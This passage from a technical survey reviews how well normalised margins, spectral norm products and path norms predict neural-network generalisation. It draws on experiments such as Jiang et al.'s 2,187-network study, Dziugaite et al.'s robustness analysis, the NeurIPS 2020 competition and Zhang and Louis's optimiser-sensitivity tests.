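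A simplified version of their linear example shows why. Let each input be the sum of a signal of length 1, whose sign is the label, and random noise in all other directions. Suppose there are n training examples, the noise in each has length √n, and there are so many dimensions that the noise vectors are practically perpendicular to each other. Three classifiers with weight vectors of length 1 are then possible:

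- A classifier that uses only the signal has a margin of 1 on every training example and makes no errors on new ones.
- A classifier that uses only the noise adds up the n noise vectors, each with the sign of its label, and rescales the sum to length 1. It also has a margin of 1 on every training example, because it has memorised them all, but it does no better than chance on new ones.
- An equal mixture of the two has a margin of √2, the largest possible.

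The signal and noise classifiers are twins in the sense of Farhang and colleagues, because they have the same normalised margins but opposite test results. However, a classifier must use the signal to get a normalised margin close to √2. On a new example, the memorised noise contributes almost nothing, so the signal determines the prediction.

Glasgow and colleagues also prove that classical margin bounds cannot reproduce this jump, because such bounds change only gradually with the margin. Farhang and colleagues did not measure the largest margin their networks could have reached, so their counterexamples do not show whether near-maximal margins would have predicted test accuracy.

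### Three ways to change the margin

In more ordinary training, test accuracy did follow the normalised margin. Farhang and colleagues trained two-layer networks on 1,000 correctly labelled MNIST images and changed the margin in three ways:

- They varied the size of the initial weights and kept the target at 1. Larger initial weights lead to larger final weights and so to smaller normalised margins.
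- They varied the target and kept the initial weights the same, without constraining the norms.
- They varied the target and fixed the Frobenius norms with the full recipe.

They then plotted test accuracy against the target margin divided by the product of the layers' Frobenius norms. The three curves nearly coincided, and accuracy rose with the normalised margin. Changing a network's margin always means changing something else about its training, so agreement between different methods is the best available evidence that the margin itself matters.

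However, the first two methods are less independent than they look. If we triple every weight in a two-layer ReLU network without biases, its outputs become nine times as large. Training the scaled network towards a margin of 1 is then the same problem as training the original towards a margin of 1/9, apart from the step size. If the experiment scaled both layers equally, the first two curves would agree for this reason alone. The third method is a stronger test because it fixes the norms throughout training.

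A different cause could also explain all three curves. When the target is small compared with the initial outputs, the weights hardly need to change, and the network may behave like a fixed set of random features, with little learning in the hidden layer. Farhang and colleagues mention this possible connection but do not separate its effect from that of the margin.

### Margins as signal over noise

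Farhang and colleagues use a model of extremely wide networks to explain why margins matter in some experiments and not in others. If we draw all the weights of such a network at random, its outputs at any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. A random function with this property is called a Gaussian process. If σ sets the size of the weights in each of the L layers, the outputs are proportional to σ^L.

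Now keep only those random networks whose outputs on the training examples are exactly +γ or −γ, depending on the label. At a new input, their outputs are normally distributed with

mean γ · A and standard deviation σ^L · B,

where A and B depend on the data and the architecture but not on γ or σ. The mean is the signal, on which the networks agree on average, and the spread around it is noise. The ratio of signal to noise is proportional to γ/σ^L, which serves as the normalised margin in this model.

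For example, suppose there is one training image with label +1, and across random networks the outputs for this image and a new one have a correlation of 0.6. If the outputs have standard deviation σ^L before training, the outputs for the new image have mean 0.6γ and standard deviation 0.8σ^L after training. When γ/σ^L = 1, this mean is 0.75 standard deviations above zero, and about 77% of the networks give the new image a positive output. When γ/σ^L = 10, the mean is 7.5 standard deviations above zero, and practically all of the networks do.

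Averaging the outputs of m networks leaves the mean unchanged and divides the standard deviation by √m. An average of 100 networks should therefore behave like a single network with ten times the normalised margin.

Farhang and colleagues tested this on networks with 2,048 units per layer that classified digits as even or odd, with target margins from 0.001 to 10. Single networks with large margins were as accurate as averages of many networks with small margins, and the curves closely resembled those of the Gaussian process. The idea comes from *Kernel Interpolation as a Bayes Point Machine* (Bernstein, Farhang and Yue, 2021), which compared one large-margin network with the majority vote of 501 small-margin ones. Both had much lower test error than a typical small-margin network. *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (Bernstein, 2022) describes their performance as similar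 but not identical.

In this model a larger margin removes noise but cannot correct the mean. With random labels the mean is useless at new inputs, so a larger margin only makes the networks' useless predictions more similar, which fits the reversal experiment. The model also allows functions that have any given margin and behave badly away from the training data. A random draw is unlikely to produce such a function, but training on an attack set selects for them.

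The model matters in practice for people who estimate uncertainty from the disagreement between several trained networks. If every network has a large normalised margin, they may all converge to nearly the same function and agree even where they are wrong. Farhang and colleagues suggest training networks used this way to small margins.

### Trained networks and random draws

The Gaussian-process model treats a trained network as a random draw from all the networks that fit the data. *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) found some support for this. On small training sets, random networks that happened to fit the data reached test accuracy comparable to that of networks trained with stochastic gradient descent.

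Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, showed that the similarity in test accuracy between trained and random networks depended on the size of the initial weights. They used LeNet, an early convolutional network, and 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7. With initial weights between −1 and 1, as in the earlier study, trained networks had an average test accuracy of 83.6%, against 82.8% for random ones. With smaller, more standard initial weights, the accuracy of trained networks rose to 96.3%. Large initial weights produce large scores, so the cross-entropy loss is almost zero as soon as the network fits the images. Training then practically stops while the normalised margins are still small.

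Margins do not account for the whole difference in test accuracy. Peleg and Hein divided each margin by the network's steepest gradient at any training or test image, then computed the loss from these normalised margins. After one epoch, networks with standard initial weights had normalised losses similar to those of random networks. But at equal normalised loss, the networks with standard initial weights had higher average test accuracy, which agrees with the results for the sampled twins.

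They also found that the choice of divisor can reverse the apparent effect of width on accuracy. Chiang and colleagues had divided by the plain product of Frobenius norms, which can grow with a network's width even if its spectral norms don't. Wider random networks were more accurate than narrower ones at equal loss by this measure, but less accurate at equal loss by the gradient-based measure. Without grouping by loss, width made almost no difference to the accuracy of random networks, while wider trained networks had larger margins and higher accuracy.

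Random networks can generalise for reasons unrelated to margins. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a network of width W and depth D, drawn at random from all those with bounded weights that fit n examples. If a smaller network of width w and depth d explains the labels, the error of the random one is at most of order

w · d · W · D / n,

up to logarithmic factors. The large network can imitate the small one in so many ways that these imitations outweigh the networks that fit the examples but generalise badly. The bound contains no margin, but it needs far more data than the five images used for the sampled twins.

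### Interventions on larger problems

Except for the sampled twins, Farhang and colleagues tested only fully connected networks on at most 1,500 MNIST images. They also gave all examples in a run the same target margin, so their experiments cannot reproduce the phase transition that Zhu and colleagues observed, in which large margins shrink while small ones grow. They compared finished networks, so they did not test whether margins can show when to stop training.

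A training method can also raise margins. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) describes a loss that pushes training margins above a chosen value, and cites the 2017 theorem as a reason to expect better generalisation. Larger margins tighten the bound only if the spectral complexity does not rise too much at the same time. It rose too much in the unconstrained random-label network.

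Constraining the spectral norms directly would prevent such a rise in the norm product. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) compares seven weight constraints in a three-layer network on CIFAR-10. The three that normalised or capped the spectral norm came within 1% of the validation accuracy of ordinary weight decay. With such a constraint and a target margin, experimenters could repeat the reversal and twin experiments on harder images while keeping the norm product under a fixed limit.

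## Ranking thousands of trained networks by norms and margins

Zhu and colleagues used normalised margins to compare epochs of one training run. Developers also want to choose between finished networks that differ in depth, width or training settings, and a measure that works for one of these tasks may fail at the other.

If the norm product overstates the Lipschitz constant by the same factor throughout a training run, the error doesn't affect comparisons within that run. But the factor can differ between networks, and might be 1,000 for one and a million for another of a different depth. The Rademacher complexity R in the bound also changes with the architecture.

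Suppose network A's quantile margin peaks at 8 when its test error reaches a minimum of 15%, and network B's peaks at 0.08 when its test error reaches a minimum of 10%. The peaks mark the best epoch of each run, but ranking the networks by margin puts the worse one first. Margins can also rank networks correctly without showing when overfitting starts. This happens if both networks' margins keep growing while their test errors rise, but the network with the larger margins still has the lower test error.

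*Distribution of Classification Margins* (2021) compares 100 trained convolutional networks that differed only in the size of their initial weights, which varied fivefold. Networks with lower test error had larger normalised margins, and the area under the curve of sorted margins, which is proportional to the average margin, predicted their relative performance. But the size of the initial weights could have predicted it too, since no other setting varied.

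### Margins at hidden layers

Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, varied many settings at once and replaced the norm product with a divisor that needs no Lipschitz estimate. They also measured margins inside the network:

1. Take the activations that an example produces at some layer, and treat the remaining layers as a classifier of those activations.
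2. Divide the example's margin by the length of its gradient with respect to the activations. This estimates how far the activations would have to move before the two highest scores tie.
3. Divide the result by the spread of the layer's activations, which is the square root of the sum of the units' variances over the training set.

In the small network whose first weight matrix is diag(2, 1) and whose second has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the input (1, 0.5) has hidden activations (2, 0.5) and a margin of 3. The gradient at the hidden layer has length 2√2, so the estimated distance is 3/(2√2), or about 1.06. Doubling the first matrix and halving the second leaves the scores unchanged but doubles this distance. It also doubles the spread of the activations, so step 3 cancels the change.

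Jiang and colleagues did this at the input and at three hidden layers, leaving out misclassified examples. They summarised each layer's distribution by its median, its quartiles, and the smallest and largest values that were not outliers. They then used linear regression to predict the generalisation gap from the logarithms of these 20 numbers.

They trained 216 nine-layer convolutional networks and 216 residual networks on CIFAR-10, and 324 residual networks on CIFAR-100. The table gives the adjusted R², which is the share of the variation in the gap that the regression accounts for, after a penalty for the number of predictors.

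| Predictors | Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Residual, CIFAR-10 | Residual, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four layers (20 numbers) | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| The same without step 3 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Best single layer (5 numbers) | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.95 |
| Margins divided by spectral complexity (5 numbers) | 0.73 | – | – |

The last row uses the normalisation of Bartlett and colleagues, which is defined only at the output. Jiang and colleagues left this normalisation out for residual networks because it was unclear how to apply the bound to them. On convolutional networks not used to fit the regression, the hidden-layer margins had an R² of 0.90, against 0.70 for the spectrally normalised margins.

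The regression still reached 0.89 without step 3, so most of the advantage does not come from the spread of the activations. The distances it used are not raw margins, however, because step 2 had already divided them by a gradient.

The regression must also be fitted to the test errors of many networks before it can predict the gap of a new one, and this fit determines the sign of each coefficient. If networks with larger spectrally normalised margins generalised worse, the regression could still fit well by predicting larger gaps for larger margins. An R² of 0.73 therefore doesn't show that networks with larger margins tended to have smaller gaps.

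The networks' training errors also differed. To get some small generalisation gaps, Jiang and colleagues used weight decay strong enough to lower training accuracy. A measure that predicts the gap well on these networks may therefore partly reflect how well each network fits its training data, which anyone can measure directly.

### One hyperparameter at a time

*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) used no regression. It varied seven hyperparameters, the settings a developer fixes before training: batch size, learning rate, depth, width, optimiser, weight decay and dropout (the share of units randomly switched off during training). Three values of each gave 3⁷ = 2,187 convolutional networks. Training on CIFAR-10 stopped at a cross-entropy loss of about 0.01, which fewer than 5% of the networks failed to reach.

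They computed more than 40 measures that are supposed to be larger for networks with a larger generalisation gap. One was the square of the norm product, and another was

(s₁ · s₂ · … · sₖ / γ)²,

where γ is the raw margin that 10% of the training examples do not exceed. Squaring has no effect on a ranking. This measure is the inverse square of the quantile margin at q = 0.1, so a larger normalised margin predicts a smaller gap. They folded batch normalisation into the kernels and computed the spectral norms with the Fourier method of Sedghi and colleagues, so loose norm estimates cannot explain the results.

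Kendall's τ over all pairs of networks can be well above zero for a measure that detects only one hyperparameter. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a measure that orders networks perfectly by depth and randomly within each depth. On their networks, it would have a τ of 0.362.

They therefore also computed τ within groups of three networks that shared six hyperparameters and differed only in the seventh. For each hyperparameter, they averaged τ over the groups in which it varied, and they called the mean of the seven averages Ψ. The measure that only detects depth has a Ψ of 0.11.

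| Hyperparameter varied | Norm product | Norm product over margin |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | −0.464 | −0.308 |
| Dropout | −0.724 | −0.782 |
| Learning rate | −0.722 | −0.702 |
| Depth | −0.909 | −0.907 |
| Optimiser | −0.197 | −0.166 |
| Weight decay | −0.142 | −0.148 |
| Width | −0.218 | −0.179 |
| Mean of the seven (Ψ) | −0.482 | −0.456 |
| All pairs (τ) | −0.559 | −0.570 |

Every score is negative. Ignoring ties, a τ of −0.570 means that ranking by the norm product divided by the margin correctly identified the network with the smaller gap in only 21.5% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. Five repetitions gave nearly the same scores, and τ was −0.540 on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs.

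Including the margin makes little difference, probably because of the stopping rule. With two classes, a loss of 0.01 corresponds to a margin of about 4.6. Networks that stop at the same loss are likely to have similar raw margins, while their norm products can differ by many orders of magnitude, so the norm product determines the order in most comparisons.

The raw margin alone was a weak predictor. The main text gives τ = 0.124 for 1/γ², but an appendix table gives −0.124. The positive sign fits the other results better. With that sign, 1/γ² scores 0.312 for batch size and −0.593 for dropout, which is consistent with the finding that dividing the norm product by the margin raises the product's score for batch size and lowers it for dropout.

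More dropout usually reduces the generalisation gap, but in these networks it went with larger norms. The norm product therefore wrongly ranked the networks with more dropout as worse.

Other measures did better, and the best was a form of sharpness based on how far the weights can change, relative to their size, before the training error reaches 10%. It had a τ of 0.484 and a positive score for all seven hyperparameters. The path norm, which sums the products of squared weights along every path through the network, had a τ of 0.373. Both measures depend on how the layers work together, whereas the norm product treats each layer separately.

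### Why deeper networks rank as worse

The score for depth arises because the norm product grows exponentially with depth, while the deeper networks usually generalised better. The networks had 7, 13 or 25 convolutional layers. Extra layers with spectral norm 1 would leave the product unchanged, but layers in real networks tend to have larger norms (about 2 for the random kernels discussed earlier). A margin of ordinary size can't offset the resulting growth.

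When only depth varied, the norm product scored −0.909, the same as the number of parameters, so it ranked the networks no better than counting their layers would have.

Jiang and colleagues tried to correct for depth by rescaling the layers so that all k have the same spectral norm but the scores stay the same. The sum of their squared norms is then

k · (s₁ · s₂ · … · sₖ)^(2/k).

These invented numbers show how the sum can reverse the order:

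| Layers | Spectral norm of each layer | Norm product | Sum of squared norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10 | 10⁷ | 700 |
| 13 | 6 | 1.3 × 10¹⁰ | 468 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 400 |

The norm product rises with depth because there are more factors, although each factor is smaller. The sum falls because the squared norms shrink faster than the number of layers grows. In the real networks, switching from the product to the sum changed the score for depth from −0.907 to +0.909, with the margin included.

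The correction doesn't change the scores for the other six hyperparameters, because among networks of equal depth the sum rises whenever the norm product divided by the margin rises. Ψ improves only to −0.197, and τ over all pairs becomes 0.064, which is close to guessing. Depth accounts for much of the negative correlation but not all of it.

### Scoring by the worst case

An average such as Ψ can hide settings in which a measure always fails. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) argue that a theory of generalisation should be judged by its worst failure (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*). They trained 10,000 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, varying depth, width, learning rate and the number of training examples, with ten random seeds for each combination.

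An environment in the study is a pair of settings that differ in one hyperparameter, for example four blocks of layers against five. Ten networks from each setting give 100 pairs. The sign-error is the share of these pairs in which the measure wrongly predicts which network has the larger gap. The robust sign-error is the highest sign-error in any environment. A measure that is always right in 99 environments and always wrong in one has an average sign-error of 1% but a robust sign-error of 100%.

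Their version of the norm product over the margin is

ln √(s₁² · s₂² · … · sₖ² / (γ² · n)) = ln(s₁ · … · sₖ) − ln γ − ½ · ln n,

where γ is again the 10th-percentile margin on the training set and n is the number of training examples. With four times as much data, the last term lowers the measure by ln 2. It therefore correctly predicts a smaller gap as long as the norm product over the margin less than doubles.

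All 24 measures they tested, including this one, had a robust sign-error of 100%, meaning that each measure was wrong for every pair in at least one environment. The spectral measures also did poorly on average, as they had in 2019.

Judging a measure by its worst result is harsh when there are thousands of environments, so Dziugaite and colleagues also looked at each hyperparameter separately. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data. Many failed in most of the environments where depth changed. On CIFAR-10, none predicted the effect of depth much better than chance, even on average, although several had done well in the 2019 study. One likely reason for the difference is that most of the networks in the 2019 study used dropout and these did not, so a measure's score depends partly on which networks the experimenters train. Norm-based measures did better than the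 others when only the learning rate changed.

With 10,000 test images, noise in the test error can also put two networks with nearly equal gaps in the wrong order. Dziugaite and colleagues discarded environments where this was likely, which left only 328 of the 4,000 environments in which width changed. The 2019 study did not filter its pairs this way, so its scores for width are probably closer to zero than they should be.

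### The 2020 competition

Both large studies tested existing measures. To encourage new ones, researchers from both studies helped run a competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020) describes the rules. Each entry was a program that took a trained network and its training data and returned a number, which was meant to be larger for networks with a larger generalisation gap. The organisers removed dropout layers and did not reveal the optimiser.

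The eight tasks contained 550 networks, all trained to nearly the same low loss. Entrants could develop their measures on four tasks, and the other four decided the winner. Some tasks were much harder than others. Test accuracy ranged from 25% to 67% in one task, but only from 90.4% to 93.6% in another.

The organisers scored entries by conditional mutual information:

1. Choose up to two hyperparameters and group the networks that share their values.
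2. For each pair of networks in a group, record which has the higher value of the measure and which has the larger gap.
3. Calculate how much the first answer reveals about the second, as a fraction of the maximum possible.
4. Repeat for other choices of hyperparameters and keep the lowest result.

The mutual information score doesn't depend on whether the relation is positive or negative. A measure that is right in 21.5% of pairs is as informative as one that is right in 78.5%, because its predictions can be reversed. If each outcome is equally common, both have a mutual information of 0.25. In the 2019 study, the norm product over the margin reached 0.248 when no hyperparameters were held fixed.

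With two hyperparameters held fixed, a spectral bound that ranked networks backwards (τ = −0.576) scored 0.056, slightly more than the best sharpness measure, which scored 0.054. A high score in the competition therefore doesn't show that a measure ranks networks in the direction its theory predicts.

*On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (Mouton, 2024) recounts the competition results. The winners, Natekar and Sharma, multiplied a measure of how well the network's hidden activations cluster by class with the network's accuracy on blends of two training images from the same class. They also proposed two margin-based measures, but neither was their best. The runners-up tested whether predictions were robust to changes in the training images, such as flips and crops.

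Neither of the two leading methods carried over well to new tasks. Between the development tasks and the final ones, the score fell by 41% for the winners and by 76% for the runners-up.

### Later work on the same networks

The organisers later released the networks, and other researchers tested new measures on them. *On Predicting Generalization using GANs* (2021) trained an image generator on the training data and used each classifier's accuracy on the generated images to predict its generalisation gap. This scored far higher than the top three teams on the tasks that used CIFAR-10 or networks similar to VGG. The method resembles making a substitute test set. As *Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023) points out, it is useful in practice but doesn't link generalisation to any property of the network.

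Mouton measured margins, meaning distances to the decision boundary, at the input and at hidden layers. In many cases, networks with larger margins did not have clearly lower test error. Mislabelled training images and training images corrupted by noise also had very different effects on the margins.

Mouton's own measure, the constrained margin, generally predicted generalisation better than the other margin measures, and it also outperformed other recent complexity measures on the competition's networks. It restricts the search for the nearest point on the boundary to principal components of the training data, the directions in which the images vary most, because an ordinary search may end at an image unlike any in the data.

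The constrained margin's success does not extend to the norm product, which is not used to calculate that margin and which also covers differences between inputs that never occur between real images. Mouton's tests used only small images and networks with 2 to 12 layers, and they included no residual networks.

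## The same network with another optimiser, learning rate or amount of data

The large comparisons tested whether a measure ranks networks correctly when their test errors differ. A good measure should also change little when a new training setting leaves test error almost the same, and it should improve when more data lowers test error. Norm-based measures often do neither, even when divided by the margin.

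### More data and larger bounds

In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) trained five-layer fully connected networks with 1,024 units per layer on MNIST training sets of different sizes n. They updated the weights after each example and stopped when 99% of the training examples had a raw margin of at least 10.

As the number of training examples n grew, test error fell roughly as n^(−0.43), while the norm product grew roughly in proportion to n. Ten times as much data divided the test error by about 2.7 and multiplied the norm product by about ten. Training stopped once 99% of the examples reached a fixed raw margin, so the normalised version of that margin fell about tenfold, and ranking the networks by it would put the most accurate one last.

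Both 2017 bounds, computed with γ = 10, grew at least as fast as n^0.68, or nearly fivefold for ten times the data. Both divide by √n, which lowers the norm product's exponent from 1 to 0.5, but their correction factors raise it again to at least 0.68. Larger values of γ did not remove the growth, and noisy labels can't explain it because all the labels were correct.

The result depends on how the networks were trained. The bounds behaved better with larger batches. In the comparison by Dziugaite and colleagues, most measures correctly predicted the effect of more data.

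### When every uniform bound fails

Nagarajan and Kolter traced the problem to uniform convergence, the requirement that a bound hold for every network in a class at once. They proved that it can fail completely for three kinds of classifier trained by gradient descent: a linear classifier with far more weights than examples, a wide ReLU network, and an infinitely wide network with exponential activations and fixed hidden weights. Even if the class contains only classifiers that training produces, all with a test error of at most ε, a uniform bound on the gap between training and test error is still at least 1 − ε.

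A simplified linear example shows how this can happen. Each input is a signal of length 1, whose sign is the label, plus random noise of squared length 2n in a huge number of other directions. After one step of gradient descent from zero, the weight vector is proportional to the sum of the n training inputs, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1. Ignoring the constant of proportionality, a training example has a margin of about 3n, with n from the signal and 2n from its own memorised noise. A new example has a margin of about n, because its noise is nearly perpendicular to the memorised noise. The classifier therefore makes almost no errors on new data.

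If we now reverse the noise in every training example but keep the signals and labels, the margins become n − 2n = −n, so the classifier gets every example wrong. Yet the reversed sample was exactly as likely as the original. A bound that holds for all typical samples and all classifiers that training produces has to allow for this difference of nearly 100 percentage points.

The argument applies to two-sided bounds, such as Rademacher bounds, which limit the difference between training and test error in both directions. A one-sided bound would not have to cover the reversed sample, where the test error is lower than the training error. However, Nagarajan and Kolter show that PAC-Bayes bounds, which are usually stated in one-sided form, also become nearly useless in their settings. They leave open whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with explicit regularisation, such as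 weight decay.

One reviewer for NeurIPS thought the claim in the title was wrong, but the conference gave Nagarajan and Kolter its award for outstanding new directions. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, wrote a fuller reply. They point out that the learning problem in these examples grows with the amount of data, so the classical definition of uniform convergence doesn't apply, and they extend the definition to cover such cases. They agree that the learned classifiers themselves have no useful uniform bound, but they apply one to a surrogate, a second classifier that resembles the learned one:

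gap of the learned classifier = (its test error − the surrogate's test error) + the surrogate's gap + (the surrogate's training error − its training error).

Only the surrogate's gap needs a uniform bound. In the linear example, the surrogate could be the classifier that uses only the signal. It is the same for every training set, and it classifies new examples almost exactly as the learned classifier does.

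This makes uniform convergence usable as a method of proof again but doesn't help anyone measure a real network. For linear regression, Negrea and colleagues use a surrogate fitted to the training data with noise-free labels, which nobody has in practice. Nagarajan later turned to estimating test error from unlabelled data, without any measure of complexity.

### The path norm

Researchers often consider the path norm the strongest norm-based measure for ReLU networks. It is the square root of a sum over all paths from an input to an output, where each path contributes the product of its squared weights. To compute it, we square every weight, feed the network an input of all ones, add up the outputs and take the square root.

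Suppose a small network has first matrix diag(2, 1) and second matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). To compute the path norm, we square every weight and use an input of ones. The hidden values are then 4 and 1 and both outputs are 5, so the path norm is √(5 + 5) = √10, about 3.16. The product of the matrices' spectral norms is 4. Halving the weight into the first hidden unit and doubling the weights out of it changes the product of spectral norms but not the path norm, because the product of the weights along each path stays the same.

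The norm product limits the path norm. Each column of a weight matrix is the layer's response to an input of length 1, so its squared entries add up to at most s², where s is the layer's spectral norm. Passing through the squared layer therefore multiplies the sum of the values by at most s². With d inputs this gives

path norm ≤ √d · s₁ · s₂ · … · sₖ.

The path norm does not limit the norm product in the same way. If the first layer has nonzero weights into only one hidden unit, and the second layer has nonzero weights from only a different one, the path norm is zero but the norm product can be any size. The path norm is also not an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. A network with one input, one output and 100 hidden units whose weights are all 1 multiplies positive inputs by 100, but its path norm is 10.

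### Switching from SGD to Adam

In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) tested how stable such measures are under small changes in training. They trained a ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST, small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes. They compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, which adds part of the previous update to each new one, and Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. Their path norm is also divided by √n.

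| Training | Path norm as n grows from 100 to 50,000 | Path norm over the epochs |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, learning rate 0.01 | starts near 10⁵ and falls steadily | near 500, then declines slowly |
| Adam, learning rate 0.01 | near 0.1, falls and rises | rises from about 0.01 to 1 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | starts at 10⁵ to 10⁶ and falls by four orders of magnitude | drops fast, then rises moderately |

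The changes barely affected test error. Dividing by the margin didn't help much. With SGD, it lowered the first curve about tenfold but didn't change its shape.

Training accuracy reached 100% at about epoch 27 with SGD and epoch 114 with Adam, at the same learning rate. After that, the path norm fell with SGD and rose with Adam, and so did the path norm divided by the margin. Zhang and Louis suggest that cross-entropy keeps increasing the scale of the scores and that Adam amplifies this growth. That can't be the whole explanation, because multiplying the last layer by a constant changes the path norm and the margin by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged.

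The learning rate can reverse the relation between the path norm and the difficulty of the task. Zhang and Louis trained networks with SGD on 10,000 images and corrupted increasing shares of the labels. As the corruption increased, the path norm fell at a learning rate of 0.001 but rose at 0.1. Someone who saw only the results at 0.001 would conclude that networks with smaller path norms generalise worse.

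### Margins and spectral norms separately

The inverse of the raw margin was much steadier than the path norm. Over the epochs it dropped quickly with both optimisers and then levelled off, at a slightly higher value with Adam. It varied less regularly with the amount of data. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 with Adam, it fell smoothly at a learning rate of 0.001 but stalled partway at 0.01, although the accuracy curve showed no such stall.

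Spectral measures were more sensitive. Zhang and Louis measured the distance of the weights from their initial values in spectral norm. After training accuracy reached 100%, this distance drifted up with Adam and gently down with SGD. As the amount of data increased, the distance fell and then rose with Adam, but fell steadily with SGD.

To compare many measures, the researchers trained three architectures on two data sets with seven learning rates, two optimisers, two stopping rules and eight random seeds. They then paired networks that had the same architecture and data and test errors within one percentage point of each other, and recorded the factor by which each measure differed within each pair. The table gives the typical factor.

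| Measure | Typical factor between two equally accurate networks |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 1 |
| Inverse margin | 1.2 |
| Path norm | 2.9 |
| Path norm over margin | 2.6 |
| Depth-corrected sum of squared spectral norms, over margin | 2.4 |
| Norm product over margin | about 10²⁸ |

The norm product varied even more between networks with different training settings, and little of that spread is due to random seeds. The figure for the inverse margin is low partly because half of the settings stopped training once the loss fell below 0.01, which gives networks similar raw margins.

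The factor of 10²⁸ looks worse than it is. Among networks of equal depth, the norm product and the depth-corrected sum are fixed powers of each other, so they rank networks in the same order, yet the sum's factor is only 2.4. On the logarithmic scale that Zhang and Louis use, the spread for ResNet-50 is 58 times as large for the product as for the sum on both data sets. Their score therefore shows that the size of the norm product means little across training settings, but not that the product ranks networks any worse than the sum does. The reversals under label corruption are stronger evidence, because no change of scale can undo them.

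### Larger weights, same predictions

Zhang and Louis also changed the weights without changing the network's predictions. They used a fully connected network with a fixed last layer and a normalisation layer after every hidden layer, so multiplying all its trainable weights by c > 0 leaves every output the same.

When the weights are c times as large, the gradient is c times smaller. The learning rate must then be c² times as large to move the weights c times as far and keep the two networks equivalent. Zhang and Louis prove that a run with a fixed learning rate and fixed weight decay is exactly equivalent to one in which the learning rate grows exponentially and the weight decay changes over time. After t steps, the second run's weights are α^(−t) times as large as the first's, where α is slightly below 1. With α = 0.9999, they are about 22,000 times as large after 100,000 steps, but both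 runs compute the same function at every step.

When Zhang and Louis varied α on MNIST, path norms grew by many orders of magnitude while test error barely changed. Dividing the norms by the margin can't correct for this growth, because the margins don't change.

Normalised margins can avoid this flaw. Zhu and colleagues fold batch normalisation into the kernels, which cancels the growth of the weights, but a divisor computed from the raw weights would still grow with them.

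### A bound on functions instead of weights

As a steadier alternative, Zhang and Louis recommend a PAC-Bayes bound that Valle-Pérez and Louis published in 2020. Let P be the probability that a network with random weights fits all n training labels. For a two-class problem, a classifier drawn at random from those that fit the labels satisfies, with high probability,

−ln(1 − test error) < (ln(1/P) + ln n + a small allowance for bad luck) / (n − 1).

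If n = 10,000 and P = e^(−1500), the limit on test error is about 14%. If random networks produced every labelling equally often, P would be 2^(−n) and the limit would be about 50%, no better than guessing. Simple patterns have a lower limit because random networks produce them more often.

In practice, Zhang and Louis approximate P with the Gaussian-process model of very wide networks. They compared the bound with the path norm for a ResNet-50 trained on 10,000 MNIST images in two classes, with intact or independently scrambled pixels:

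| Images | Optimiser | Test error | Path norm | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| intact | SGD | 2.2% | 2,980 | 10.1% |
| intact | Adam | 1.6% | 0.17 | 10.1% |
| scrambled | SGD | 46.0% | 117 | 50.4% |
| scrambled | Adam | 43.7% | 0.08 | 50.4% |

Scrambling the pixels made the networks nearly useless but lowered the path norm with both optimisers. The bound rose as it should.

The bound is steady because it depends only on the architecture and the training data. For the same reason, it has the same value for SGD and Adam, and at every epoch after the network has fitted the data, so a developer can't use it to decide when to stop training. The Gaussian process also leaves out feature learning, the changes in hidden layers that can help real networks outperform infinitely wide ones.

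### Using a measure within one recipe

A measure should sometimes change with the optimiser, because different optimisers can produce classifiers with different test error. Zhang and Louis accept this, and object only to measures that change a lot when predictions and test error stay nearly the same.

A developer who keeps the architecture, optimiser and learning rate fixed can avoid many of these swings. Stopping rules based on normalised margins do this by comparing epochs of a single run. But the drift after 100% training accuracy also happens within a run, so a late rise in the norm product could look like a phase transition even if test error is stable. Anyone using such a rule would need to check it on runs with the same recipe, including some that don't overfit.

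### Corrupted test images

A measure's usefulness can also depend on the test images. In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) trained three convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10 under many settings and tested them on clean images, corrupted images and sequences of slightly perturbed images. They scored each measure with a version of Ψ, the averaged Kendall's τ from the 2019 study. The score is positive if larger values of the measure go with larger gaps between training and test accuracy.

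| Measure | Clean | Corrupted | Perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse margin | 0.051 | 0.190 | 0.233 |
| Norm product | −0.060 | −0.077 | −0.116 |
| Sum of spectral norms | −0.057 | −0.079 | −0.103 |
| Sum of log Frobenius norms | 0.138 | −0.017 | −0.058 |

Nakai and colleagues call the last measure "path.norm", but it is the logarithm of the product of the layers' Frobenius norms, so its scores are not evidence about the usual path norm. The spectral norms come from reshaped kernels, which can understate a layer's true norm.

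The inverse margin became more informative on altered images, but mostly in one architecture. On corrupted images it scored 0.436 for Network in Network, a convolutional design from 2013, but averaged only about 0.07 for the other two. Part of the signal comes from training accuracy. When Nakai and colleagues instead measured the drop from clean to corrupted test accuracy, the overall score fell from 0.190 to 0.101.

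The way the inverse margin is computed may also improve its predictions. It uses the 10th percentile of the margins on the training examples, which is negative if a network misclassifies more than 10% of them. The inverse is then also negative, so the measure predicts a small generalisation gap, and networks that fit their training data poorly do tend to have small gaps.

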